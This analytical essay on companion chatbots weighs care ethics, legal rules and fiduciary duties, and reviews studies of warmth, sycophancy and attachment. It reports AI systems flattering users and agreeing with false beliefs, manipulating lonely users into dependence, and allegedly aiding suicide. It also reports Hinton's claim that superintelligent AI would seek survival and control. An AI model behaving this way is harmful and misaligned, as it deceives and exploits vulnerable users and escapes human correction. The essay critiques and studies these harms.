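Replika's website has advertised "The AI companion who cares". Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) argue in *Missing the human in AI* that this promise is false and harms the people who accept it. In September 2023 each of them opened a free account, talked to a Replika for about two weeks and kept a journal. One asked a chatbot set up as a friend for an ordinary selfie and received a blurred "romantic" one, with an invitation to pay for the premium version. The same researcher felt sorry for the chatbot because it kept getting confused and apologising, and bought it a pair of jeans. The researcher was not enjoying the conversations, but once kept chatting for half an hour after hearing that dinner was ready.

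Drawing on care theory, Monti and colleagues argue that people care for one another because they know what it is to be needy and vulnerable. A chatbot has no such experience, so a user who confides in it places real trust in an interlocutor who isn't there. They regard this as an indirect form of dehumanisation and do not expect a better language model to remove it. Noddings's account supports part of their argument, because she thought caring required a carer who was truly absorbed in the other person.

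The journals illustrate this argument but provide little independent support for it. Three academics used one product briefly, in a version that is now three years old, and they were looking for problems. They also recorded some good replies. For example, when one of them pretended to be spreading malicious stories about a colleague on sick leave, the chatbot suggested considering the colleague's point of view.

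If the argument about feeling is right, a machine cannot be a carer in Noddings's sense, but developers can still use care as a standard for its conduct. The law already holds people to standards of conduct regardless of their feelings. A trustee who dislikes a beneficiary must still act loyally, and under Bender's rule Bigan would have had to throw Yania a rope whatever he felt about him. Similarly, a chatbot that tells the widower to get help for his swollen ankles has done the right thing, even if it feels no concern for him. Kirk and colleagues add that a relationship with an AI system affects people mainly because they perceive it as a relationship, whether or not the system has feelings. That makes the system's conduct more important, since it has no sympathy to restrain it.

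The objection is much stronger against systems that claim to have feelings. Monti and colleagues cite research on Replika users who attended to their chatbot's supposed needs at the expense of their own. They resemble the women at Gilligan's second level, who cared for others but not for themselves, except that the users' sacrifice benefits nobody. A system that met a standard of care would not tell the widower that it had missed him.

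Monti and colleagues are more hopeful about systems that help people deal with one another. They mention Wysa, a mental health chatbot that follows set rules and offers access to human therapists, though it does not always connect users with one in time. However honest and well behaved a chatbot is, the widower would still be without anyone who cares about him if he has nobody else. But it can encourage him to go back to his card game.

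### Care-washing

Green, who helped to create Civic AI, also criticises companies that talk about care. In July 2026, *AI companies are adopting 'care language'*, by Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney, warned of "care-washing", the use of caring words to disguise conduct that serves the company. They mentioned Anthropic's constitution alongside the company's $965 billion valuation. A business that earns more when people use its product more has a reason to encourage dependence. It may also collect valuable data on how people in a care home move, speak and behave. They wrote that the caring thing would often be to discourage someone from using the system.

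They also worried that people who get used to saying that machines care may come to expect less from care and accept a lack of human company more readily. The council that replaced Elaine McDonald's night-time carer with incontinence pads could make similar savings by giving a lonely resident a chatbot. Their other worry was that the companies may gain the moral prestige of caring while doing nothing for human carers, most of whom are women and many of whom are badly paid.

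This criticism applies to companies that fail to meet a standard of care, so it gives no reason to abandon the standard. Without one, it would be hard to say what was wrong with a chatbot that politely and lawfully kept the widower talking until dawn. The criticism also suggests testing a company's sincerity by asking whether it designs the chatbot to end conversations that are doing him no good, whether it is content for him to use the chatbot less in May than in January, and whether it refuses to use what he says about his wife to sell him things.

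A company cannot be the only judge of its own answers, though. Even a sincere company whose chatbot sends the widower back to his friends may lose him to a competitor whose chatbot flatters him. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) points out that caring about something does not make one good, since drug cartels care about their operations too. It argues that ethical care also needs accountability, autonomy, reciprocity and freedom from domination. Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues, who also defend care, do not trust companies to provide it voluntarily. They want minimum standards and independent oversight, with carers involved in setting them.

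### "You can't fire your mother"

The best-known call for caring machines comes from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He was concerned with humanity's survival, not companion chatbots. Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* reports his remarks at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025. Hinton said that people would not be able to keep much more intelligent systems submissive, and that such systems would try to stay alive and gain control. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby". He therefore wanted developers to build "maternal instincts" into AI, so that it would still care about people when it no longer had to obey them. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. He admitted that he did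 not know how to build in such instincts.

Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher and a friend of Hinton's, called this "the wrong way to frame it". She wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said nobody should give up their dignity because a tool is powerful. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that she still described AI as a tool a year later, on a panel with Hinton.

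Other critics objected to the metaphor of AI as a mother. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, called it sexist, though not necessarily in intent, because it assumes that care is feminine and that women naturally sacrifice themselves. She thought a small, privileged group was imagining a selfless woman who would make its dangerous systems safe, when people needed governance and accountability. She also cited the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that maternal feeling depends on bodily chemistry that computers lack. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quoted the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who had written in 2022 that men built up the idea of a maternal instinct over decades and called it science.

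These critics are right about the stereotype. Women and men differ only slightly in how much they reason from care, and fathers look after babies too. The psychologist Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, looks to caregivers of all kinds, including grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers, for guidance on alignment. Hinton could do the same without weakening his argument.

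*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) treats care as a boundary on what a system may do, rather than as a maternal instinct. The system can pursue its own goals, but no goal, however valuable, may make crossing the boundary worthwhile. This requirement is more definite than an instinct, although someone would still have to define the boundary. It resembles a right more than a feeling, because a right also holds when someone would gain by violating it.

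Even without the stereotype, a parent and baby are a poor model for an adult and a companion chatbot. Hinton has said we need "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because "you can't fire your mother". Hoagland's objection to Noddings's use of mother and child applies here. The widower, unlike a baby, can judge his own interests and leave. Tang's sixth principle also requires that people be able to shut a system down. If he tires of the chatbot, he should be able to delete it without getting a message asking him to stay.

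## The case for legal rules as the standard for AI in close relationships

The company that runs the widower's chatbot mostly determines whether he gets that message. If its managers decide that pleading keeps customers, and no law forbids it, he can do little except complain. People who favour legal rules think that anyone who confides in an AI system needs more reliable protection than a company's good intentions, much as Waldron thought spouses needed more reliable protection than affection.

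### Whose values?

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general argument for law. It compares three standards that a developer could train an AI system to meet. An intent-aligned system does what its user or owner wants, so it will help a user who wants to commit fraud. A value-aligned system also keeps within ethical limits, which the developer usually chooses. A law-aligned system serves its user loyally but refuses to break the law.

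O'Keefe and colleagues worry about value-alignment because they think people can reasonably object when a few developers choose values for everyone. A quarrel over Google's Gemini in early 2024 illustrates the worry. Google had tuned its image generator to show a range of people, and it drew racially diverse German soldiers of 1943. Critics concluded that the company's staff were building their politics into the product. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law has a better claim to obedience because elected legislators make it and independent judges interpret it. People can also ask a court to settle a disagreement about what a law means, but not a disagreement about ethics.

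This argument applies well to close relationships. The widower says he prefers his chatbot to his card game. A company that trains the chatbot to send him back to his friends is acting on its own view of how to live well in old age. Most people may share that view, but a contented recluse would not. Nobody elected the company to decide, whereas a legislator who wanted to impose the same view would have to defend it in public and could lose office over it.

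It is also easier to check whether a company followed a legal rule than to judge the quality of a conversation. The company can read the rule before it designs the product, and a court can punish the company for breaking it.

Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that precise rules give power to the people who write them, while broad standards give it to whoever applies them. In a lawsuit, a judge who works for neither side applies the standards, but Claude, which applies Anthropic's mostly judgment-based constitution, is the company's own product. Mor and colleagues generally approve of the constitution's breadth, but they want more precise wording for the gravest dangers and regret that the document never mentions human rights.

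O'Keefe and colleagues were writing about AI agents that can do an expert's work on a computer, not companion chatbots. They were especially concerned with government, where an agent willing to break the law could help an official abuse his power. They do not claim that law should be the only limit on such systems, and they acknowledge that many immoral acts are legal, often for good reason. Keeping a lonely man talking until dawn is probably one such act. Their argument about legitimacy is also limited to laws passed "in a republic", whereas a chatbot that obeyed every government would obey unelected ones too.

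They also want the law to place duties on AI agents themselves. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether an AI agent could have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. The companion laws passed so far bind only companies. A chatbot that followed the law itself would refuse if its company told it to claim to be human where the law forbids it. But O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current training methods often fail, so nobody can yet guarantee that the chatbot would refuse.

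### What companion laws require

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Most also impose duties towards children.

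California and New York acted early. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, lets injured users sue. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) contains that state's main duties, and its *Enforcement* (2025) contains the penalties. A second New York law, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on AI services that imitate human personality.

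| Law | Main duties | Who can enforce it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (2025) | Tell users it is AI if a reasonable person might think it human. Keep and publish a procedure for suicide and self-harm. For known minors, give a reminder to take a break every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual images | Anyone whom a violation injures | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees and a court order to comply |
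| New York, first law (2025) | Tell every user, at the start and every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. Detect suicidal talk and refer the user to crisis services | The state attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day, paid into a suicide prevention fund |
| New York, second law (2026) | Keep twelve "unsafe" features away from anyone under 18 | The state attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also take the company's profits and order it to destroy data and algorithms |
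| China, draft (2025) | Watch for signs of dependence and intervene. Give a reminder after two hours' continuous use. Let users leave easily | Government regulators | Warnings, orders to correct the fault and, in serious cases, suspension of the service |

California passed a second law in 2026, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that it is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips. The law limits how long minors can talk to a chatbot and requires the company to alert parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A company that fails to act could be liable. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the bill.

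These laws differ widely in what they count as a companion. Under the first New York law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), a system counts only if it remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. The definition leaves out systems designed and marketed mainly for research or technical help, so a young person who confides in a coding tutor might get no protection. The second New York law covers almost any chatbot that can hold a continuing conversation, unless it serves a narrow purpose and cannot talk about anything else.

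New York's second law also shows how far a rule can depart from what a caring person would do. The banned features include flattery, claims to have human emotions and encouragement to keep the conversations secret. They also include asking unprompted questions about a child's feelings and using anything personal the child said more than twelve hours earlier. Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she makes herself sick after meals, and on Wednesday asks it for a strict diet. The law bans replies that facilitate disordered eating, but read literally, it also stops the chatbot from using what she said on Monday, which may be the only sign that the diet would be dangerous.

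A legislator could reply that a chatbot with no memory of a girl's troubles is less likely to become her closest confidant, and that she may then tell a parent or a school nurse instead. That is a reasonable assumption for most children. Going without that memory also avoids the sensitive records that Xu and colleagues' scheme would require, but it gives up the chance to help a girl who will tell nobody else. The attorney general can issue regulations under the law, and an exception for signs of danger would be a good use of that power.

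To give children separate protections, a company must find out which users are children. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a company in California must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. New York requires companies to offer more than one way of proving age, including one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous. The widower may therefore have to prove he is an adult before a chatbot can tell him it missed him.

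The Chinese draft does much more for adults. It would forbid companies from designing systems to replace users' social lives or make users dependent. Companies would have to help older users choose an emergency contact, and inform that person if the user's life or health was in danger. They could not offer an old person a simulation of a relative, so the widower's chatbot could not speak as his late wife. These provisions address several harms that defenders of care describe. But the draft would also require companies to train their systems on data that fits "core socialist values". And a record of who is lonely and dependent could be dangerous in the hands of a government that citizens cannot vote out.

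American rules face a different risk, because users could lose the protections in the table if Congress passed a weak national law that displaced state laws. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and governors concede that Congress could do far more than they can.

### Suing under older law

States can also use laws written long before chatbots existed. Every American state bans deceptive business practices in some form, and many also ban unfair ones. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. An activist quoted by Levy called the suits the most significant coordinated state action yet against an AI company.

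The attorneys general say OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, published that month by Tech Policy Press. In their complaints, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true or whether the old laws cover them.

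The suits will test whether a general law can protect people from a harm that legislators did not foresee. If the states win, adults will benefit as well as children, without any legislature having to write a rule about delusions. But "unfair" and "deceptive" are broad standards that lack one of the main advantages of rules, because a company learns exactly what they require of its chatbot only when a judge decides.

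Deception claims also suit some harms better than others. A state usually has to show that a company's claims were likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. A false promise of safety could meet that test, but the widower's case fits it poorly because his chatbot may have truthfully told him every evening that it was a machine. A state could argue instead that the product was unfair. Under the usual federal test, which many states follow, the company must have caused substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. The company would argue that the widower could have avoided the harm by closing the app.

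Proving causation is another obstacle. If a man becomes deluded after months of conversation, the state may have to show that ChatGPT contributed and that he would not have become just as ill without it. O'Keefe and colleagues cite this difficulty as one reason not to rely only on lawsuits after the harm. In some high-stakes settings, they would require tests before anyone uses an AI agent. California has moved in this direction for children. Levy reports that a law signed in September requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show what they have done about those risks and submit to an independent audit.

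### A lawful evening with the widower

Suppose the widower lives in New York and talks to his chatbot from nine until eleven every night, so he never reaches the three-hour reminder. The chatbot opens by telling him that he is not talking to a human, which he already knows. He never mentions suicide, and the second law doesn't cover people his age. By May he has given up his card game, though the company has complied with every rule.

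Most other states would protect the widower little better. Tobey and colleagues classify duties to prevent emotional dependence as protections for minors. Washington goes further than most states for adults by requiring companies to stop their chatbots from claiming to be human to any user. But the widower's trouble does not come from mistaking the chatbot for a human.

Cheong, Chen and colleagues discussed such slow effects with thirteen researchers at a 2025 workshop, described in *Emotional Reliance on AI*. A friend who hears the same complaint every night eventually admits to being tired of it, and the person complaining learns something about other people's limits. A chatbot never gets tired or offended, so people who get used to it may become less willing to put up with awkward silences and hurt feelings. The workshop gathered expert opinion and did not measure effects on users.

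The company can also end the relationship. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, one user wrote, "I lost my only friend overnight." Neither SB 243 nor New York's two laws require a company to warn users before it changes or closes a chatbot.

Legislators would find it hard to ban harmful attachment to chatbots, because no court could easily say when a person's fondness had become excessive. The researchers at the workshop disagreed even about whether developers should curb flattery and human-like behaviour by design or leave the choice to users. Legislators could still regulate some causes of harm for adults as well. They could forbid messages that plead with a user to stay, or require three months' notice before a company closes a companion service.

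Companies would then look for unlisted ways to keep users. A chatbot barred from pleading could give short, sad-sounding replies when the widower says goodnight. Legislators could add that tactic to the list the following year, but the list would always lag behind new tactics.

### Loyalty as a legal duty

The law has long dealt with this problem when one person has power over another's affairs. It imposes a fiduciary duty on trustees and guardians instead of listing everything they must not do. The duty's two main parts are loyalty and care. Loyalty requires a trustee to put the beneficiary's interests first, avoid conflicts of interest and make no unauthorised profit from the position, while care requires reasonable skill and attention.

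English judges enforce loyalty strictly. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market on behalf of a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The child had apparently lost nothing, since he could not have had the lease anyway. The judge still ordered the trustee to hand it over with the profits, because a trustee who could benefit from a refusal might not try hard to prevent one.

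The American law professor Jack Balkin proposed extending this idea to technology companies in "Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment" (2016). People have to trust a doctor or lawyer with private information, and cannot easily tell whether the professional is using it well. Balkin thought users were in a similar position with some online companies, so those companies should owe them similar but narrower duties. "A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law" (2021), by Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, proposed forbidding companies to design products or use data in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them.

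Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman turned the idea into a procedure for developers in "Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence" (2023). The developer identifies the setting in which people will use the system, whom it serves and what their interests are. The developer must then be loyal to those interests and take the degree of care that the setting requires. For the widower's chatbot, the developer would have to write down that it serves him and not advertisers who want information about his grief.

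A fiduciary duty would cover the chatbot that goes quiet and sad, because the company would be manipulating the widower's feelings for its own benefit, even if no rule had listed that trick in advance. The remedy would also help him, since a beneficiary can often claim the profits of disloyalty without proving a loss, as the child did in *Keech*. The widower probably cannot prove that he lost his friends because of the chatbot, but he might be able to show that the company made money by manipulating him.

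Like care, this duty arises from trust and dependence, and what it requires depends partly on the person. But a court can enforce it against a company that feels nothing for him, so it offers some protection against care-washing. However, American law does not generally treat technology companies as their users' fiduciaries. Senator Brian Schatz introduced a bill in 2018 that would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on many of them, but Congress did not pass it.

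Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known objection in "A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries" (2019). A company's directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If the company earns more when people spend longer on its product, its directors cannot be loyal to both shareholders and users. Khan and Pozen feared that a vague promise of loyalty would leave this business model in place and distract legislators from stronger measures.

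Balkin answered that directors must pursue profit within the law. If the law made them put users first on some questions, shareholders could not complain that they had obeyed it. Investment firms also have shareholders, and the law still requires them to be loyal to their clients. This resolves the formal conflict but not the practical one, because a rule that requires managers to act against their source of revenue every day is hard to enforce. A company that charges the widower a flat monthly fee has less reason to keep him talking than one that sells him extra messages or shows him advertisements, though it still wants him to renew. Legislators could therefore combine the duty with a ban on charging for companion services by the minute or the message.

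The duty of loyalty is also more definite than a duty to promote someone's best interests. A judge can usually tell whether a company profited from manipulating a user. But deciding whether the widower is better off with his chatbot would be as hard for a judge as Mnookin thought it was to decide where a child should live. Courts would do better to enforce loyalty strictly and otherwise require only basic competence.

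### An invented case: Margaret's fall

The following case is invented. Margaret is 76, lives alone in Leeds and has early dementia. Her daughter Helen pays for Margaret's AI companion, and the company has Helen's phone number. One evening Margaret tells the companion that she fell in the kitchen the day before. Her hip is sore, but she can walk. She asks it not to tell Helen, who she says will "start on about a home again".

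Margaret's remark is health information, which is strictly protected under British data protection law. The company needs a legal ground to pass it on, and Helen's paying the bill does not provide one. The main exceptions are for emergencies in which someone cannot consent and for adults at risk who cannot protect themselves, and neither clearly applies to a sore hip.

Margaret's dementia does not by itself change this. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, everyone must assume that an adult can make her own decisions unless someone establishes that she cannot. A diagnosis is not enough, and neither is an unwise choice. The test concerns one decision at one time. Margaret lacks capacity to decide whether to tell Helen only if a disturbance in her mind or brain leaves her unable to do at least one of four things:

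- understand the relevant information
- remember it long enough to decide
- use or weigh it
- communicate her decision

Margaret knows that she fell, what Helen might do and why she objects. She may be unable to manage her pension and still be able to decide whether Helen should know about the fall. Parliament wrote the Act for carers, doctors and courts, and it has no rules for how a chatbot should assess anyone. But the presumption of capacity gives the company a clear starting point, which is to keep her secret. If the companion replied "Of course" and went back to the crossword, it would respect her privacy and her right to choose.

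If the company owed Margaret a fiduciary duty, it would also have to keep her secret, at least for now. A solicitor owes loyalty to the client, even when the client's daughter pays the fees. The company could not reveal the secret to please Helen, who pays for the subscription. It also could not discourage Margaret from telling Helen in order to keep the subscription, which Helen might cancel if she moved Margaret to a home.

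A competent adviser would ask whether Margaret hit her head, what medicines she takes and whether the pain is getting worse, and would suggest that she see a doctor, so the duty of care would rule out going straight back to the crossword. The company should also have told her, before she confided in it, whether it would ever contact anyone without her permission. How much more the company owed her is uncertain, because a court judges a doctor partly by what other competent doctors do, and AI companions have no comparable profession.

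Someone who applies Tronto's phases of care notices that Margaret may be hurt and that she is afraid of losing her home. *Attentiveness* covers both needs, whereas an adviser who asks only about her hip has missed the reason for the secret. *Responsibility* is awkward because the companion is the only one who knows, but it cannot come to the house. It should therefore try to involve someone who can. *Competence* means knowing that it cannot examine a bruise.

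*Responsiveness* means asking what help Margaret would accept. She might let a doctor see her, or agree to a rail in the kitchen if nobody mentions a care home. The companion could offer to help her explain the fall to Helen in her own words. *Solidarity*, the quality of Tronto's fifth phase, means considering Helen's needs too. She is also a carer and will feel dreadful if she learns about the fall from a hospital. The other two approaches give her needs little weight of their own.

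On these facts, the three approaches can agree on what the companion should do that evening. It should not contact Helen without telling Margaret. It should ask Margaret about her injury, encourage her to get help and talk to her about why she is afraid. But privacy law only allows this help, while a fiduciary duty would require some of it and care would require nearly all of it.

The three approaches disagree more if Margaret has hit her head and takes a blood thinner, which can make bleeding inside the skull more dangerous. All three require or permit the companion to tell her plainly to go to hospital. If she understands the danger and still refuses, her legal right to refuse treatment protects her choice, and a loyal adviser would have to respect it while continuing to urge her to go. Many caring people would ring Helen anyway. Under the Chinese draft, the company would probably have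 to inform her emergency contact whatever she wanted. If Margaret becomes confused or stops answering, the disagreement largely disappears, because English law also allows the company to call for help when she cannot decide for herself.

Now suppose it is her third fall in a month and she has forgotten the first two. The Act requires people to give her all practicable help to decide before treating her as unable to, so the companion should remind her of the earlier falls and ask what she thinks of them. A ban on using old personal information, like New York's for minors, would prevent this reminder. If she then remembers the falls and still wants to keep quiet, the law supports her choice. If she cannot hold the three falls in mind long enough to weigh them, she may lack capacity for this decision.

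Even then, the Act does not automatically let Helen decide. Anyone who acts for Margaret must act in her best interests, consider her wishes and look for options that restrict her freedom less. Where practicable and appropriate, they should also consult people involved in her care, normally including Helen. Someone who reasons from care might well have wanted to involve Helen after the second fall, when Margaret could still have objected. Doing so might have prevented the third fall, but it would also have taught Margaret not to tell the companion about any later fall.

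Margaret could settle part of this while she is well. The company could ask her whom it should contact and after what kind of fall, and remind her of her answer from time to time. She could also give Helen a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, which would let Helen make such decisions only once Margaret could not. If Margaret later tells the companion to take Helen's number off the list, the company will have to first presume that she can make that choice too. If it has good reason to doubt this, it should ask someone qualified to talk to her.

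## What studies of warm and companionable AI show

Margaret's companion has to be kind to her, but it also has to be right about whether a sore hip or a bang on the head needs a doctor. Developers have worked hard to make chatbots sound kind, and researchers have begun to test whether this makes them less accurate.

### Warmth and wrong answers

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They then fine-tuned five language models, including GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished models a little further on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer.

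The researchers asked the original and warm models the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent wrong, depending on the task. The warm models did worse on every task, by 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge, 8.6 on medicine and 7.4 on average. The paper's abstract gives larger increases, of 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and to about 11 when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user says he is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model replies with sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

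The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a more dangerous example. Most models will say the idea that coughing prevents a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. The cold models made about as many mistakes as the originals, or fewer, which suggests that the warmth caused the extra mistakes. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on one of them. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so a company that ran only the usual tests might have missed the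 problem.

These model versions all date from 2024, and large developers may have better ways of training a model to be both warm and accurate. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect. The researchers also point out that people may seldom combine a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question in one message. But the widower would do that if he said he was missing his wife and supposed the heat had made his ankles swell.

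### Sounding caring

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the instructions given to GPT-4o. The researchers asked it to write "extremely warm and genuinely caring messages", as if from the user's closest friend, with plenty of reassurance, but to preserve the facts and "transform only the style". The five models trained on these messages therefore learned how a caring person sounds. Nobody trained them to find out what a user needed or whether an answer had helped.

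This does not meet Tronto's definition of care, which requires competence and responsiveness. A chatbot that soothes the widower about his ankles is not competent, and one that reassures everyone who sounds sad is not responsive, because it would say much the same to a man who was too warm and a man whose heart was failing. The experiment is therefore good evidence against measuring care by tone. It would be evidence against care as a standard only if a model trained to do everything Tronto asks for had still made more mistakes.

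A defender of care could abuse this reply by blaming every bad result on something other than real care, much as Manning said that Justice Kennedy had misapplied the ethic of care. The reply is sound here because people who disagree about abortion can still agree on whether coughing prevents a heart attack. But the experiment suggests that developers will find care hard to train. They teach models largely by example, and kind people often soften the truth, so a model that learns from them may do the same. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using examples of people who disagree warmly but honestly, as skilled therapists do, though nobody yet knows whether this would keep a model both warm and honest.

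*EthicMind* (2026) presents a method for improving empathy and ethics together in conversations that raise both emotional and ethical issues. A small Llama model using the method scored higher on both, but other AI models did most of the scoring, and the three human judges agreed with each other only moderately. None of the four scores measured factual accuracy, so the result does not answer Ibrahim and colleagues' question.

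Flattery can also harm people who are not talking to the chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a conflict with a flattering AI model became less willing to repair it. They also trusted the flattering model more, rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. It mentioned the other person less often than a non-flattering model did. If the widower complained about a quarrel at his card game, a good friend would ask how the other man saw it. A chatbot that only took the widower's side would feel more supportive, but he could lose a friend.

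### Loneliness and attachment

Some evidence suggests that companion chatbots relieve loneliness in the short term. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier research by De Freitas in which such conversations eased loneliness because people felt heard. That research included 314 people who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. But in a three-week trial, researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games, and found no overall difference in loneliness, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

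*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but so did the time people spent with others. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the season could have caused either change.

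The trial became known for a different result, that people who chatted for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and socialising less, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But the participants chose how long to chat, and a person who is becoming lonelier may well chat more. The randomised comparisons are more reliable, but their results were mixed. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose any topic. The average participant used the chatbot for a little over five minutes a day, and most had never used a companion chatbot, so the trial provides little evidence about someone who talks to one for two hours every night.

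Kirk's theory of socioaffective alignment included the idea that a chatbot may change what its user wants. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this on 3,534 British adults. They trained a vector *v*, a list of numbers that makes a Llama model seek a closer relationship with the user when someone adds it to the model's internal activity *h*. Multiplying the vector by a number λ let them choose the strength:

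altered activity = *h* + λ*v*

At λ = 1 the chatbot was very warm and sociable, disclosed things about itself and claimed to have had experiences, while at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. In the main trial, 2,028 people each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. Yet people became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions, feeling sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They got no measurable benefit to their emotional or social health. Compared with people who used the distant versions, their emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations and their social health by 0.04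 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). These results are precise enough to make a large benefit or harm from relationship-seeking unlikely, at least within a month.

Averages can hide a minority who do badly. Kirk and colleagues found that 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of dependency. They estimated that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, or for every 11 if those people also talked about emotional subjects instead of politics. The pattern is statistical and not a diagnosis, but a companion chatbot both seeks a relationship and discusses emotional subjects. Attachment was highest when relationship-seeking was set to about λ = 0.5, and the typical model released in 2025 was already close to 0.3.

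The trial supports both care and rules, since both can exclude much of the behaviour that Kirk and colleagues increased. Xu and colleagues' caring system would avoid claiming a special bond, and New York will soon ban claims of human emotion to children. The trial studied adults, which is a reason to consider extending the ban to adults. But the vector changed humour, self-disclosure and claims of feeling together, so the trial cannot show which of them a legislator should ban.

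According to *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), expressions of care can deepen reliance. One participant, who feared losing her boyfriend, told her chatbot that talking to an AI made her sad because she felt she had nobody else to turn to. A chatbot that responds with more affection may comfort her but also make her need it more. Someone who cared about her would also want to know whether she had a sister or an old friend she could call.

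### A year with a chatbot, and two weeks without one

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers about a year rather than four weeks. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept using the app intensively or for companionship had lower well-being, which the study linked mainly to spending less time with other people in person. This matches what happened to the widower between January and May, but it is weak evidence about causes. The participants chose to use the app themselves, almost two-thirds did not answer the second survey, and that one survey measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being together. The same result could have appeared if people had lost touch with their friends for some other reason.

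An earlier survey, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), found that people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, but those who confided more in them as companions reported lower well-being. It concludes that chatbots may add to a person's social network but do not replace it.

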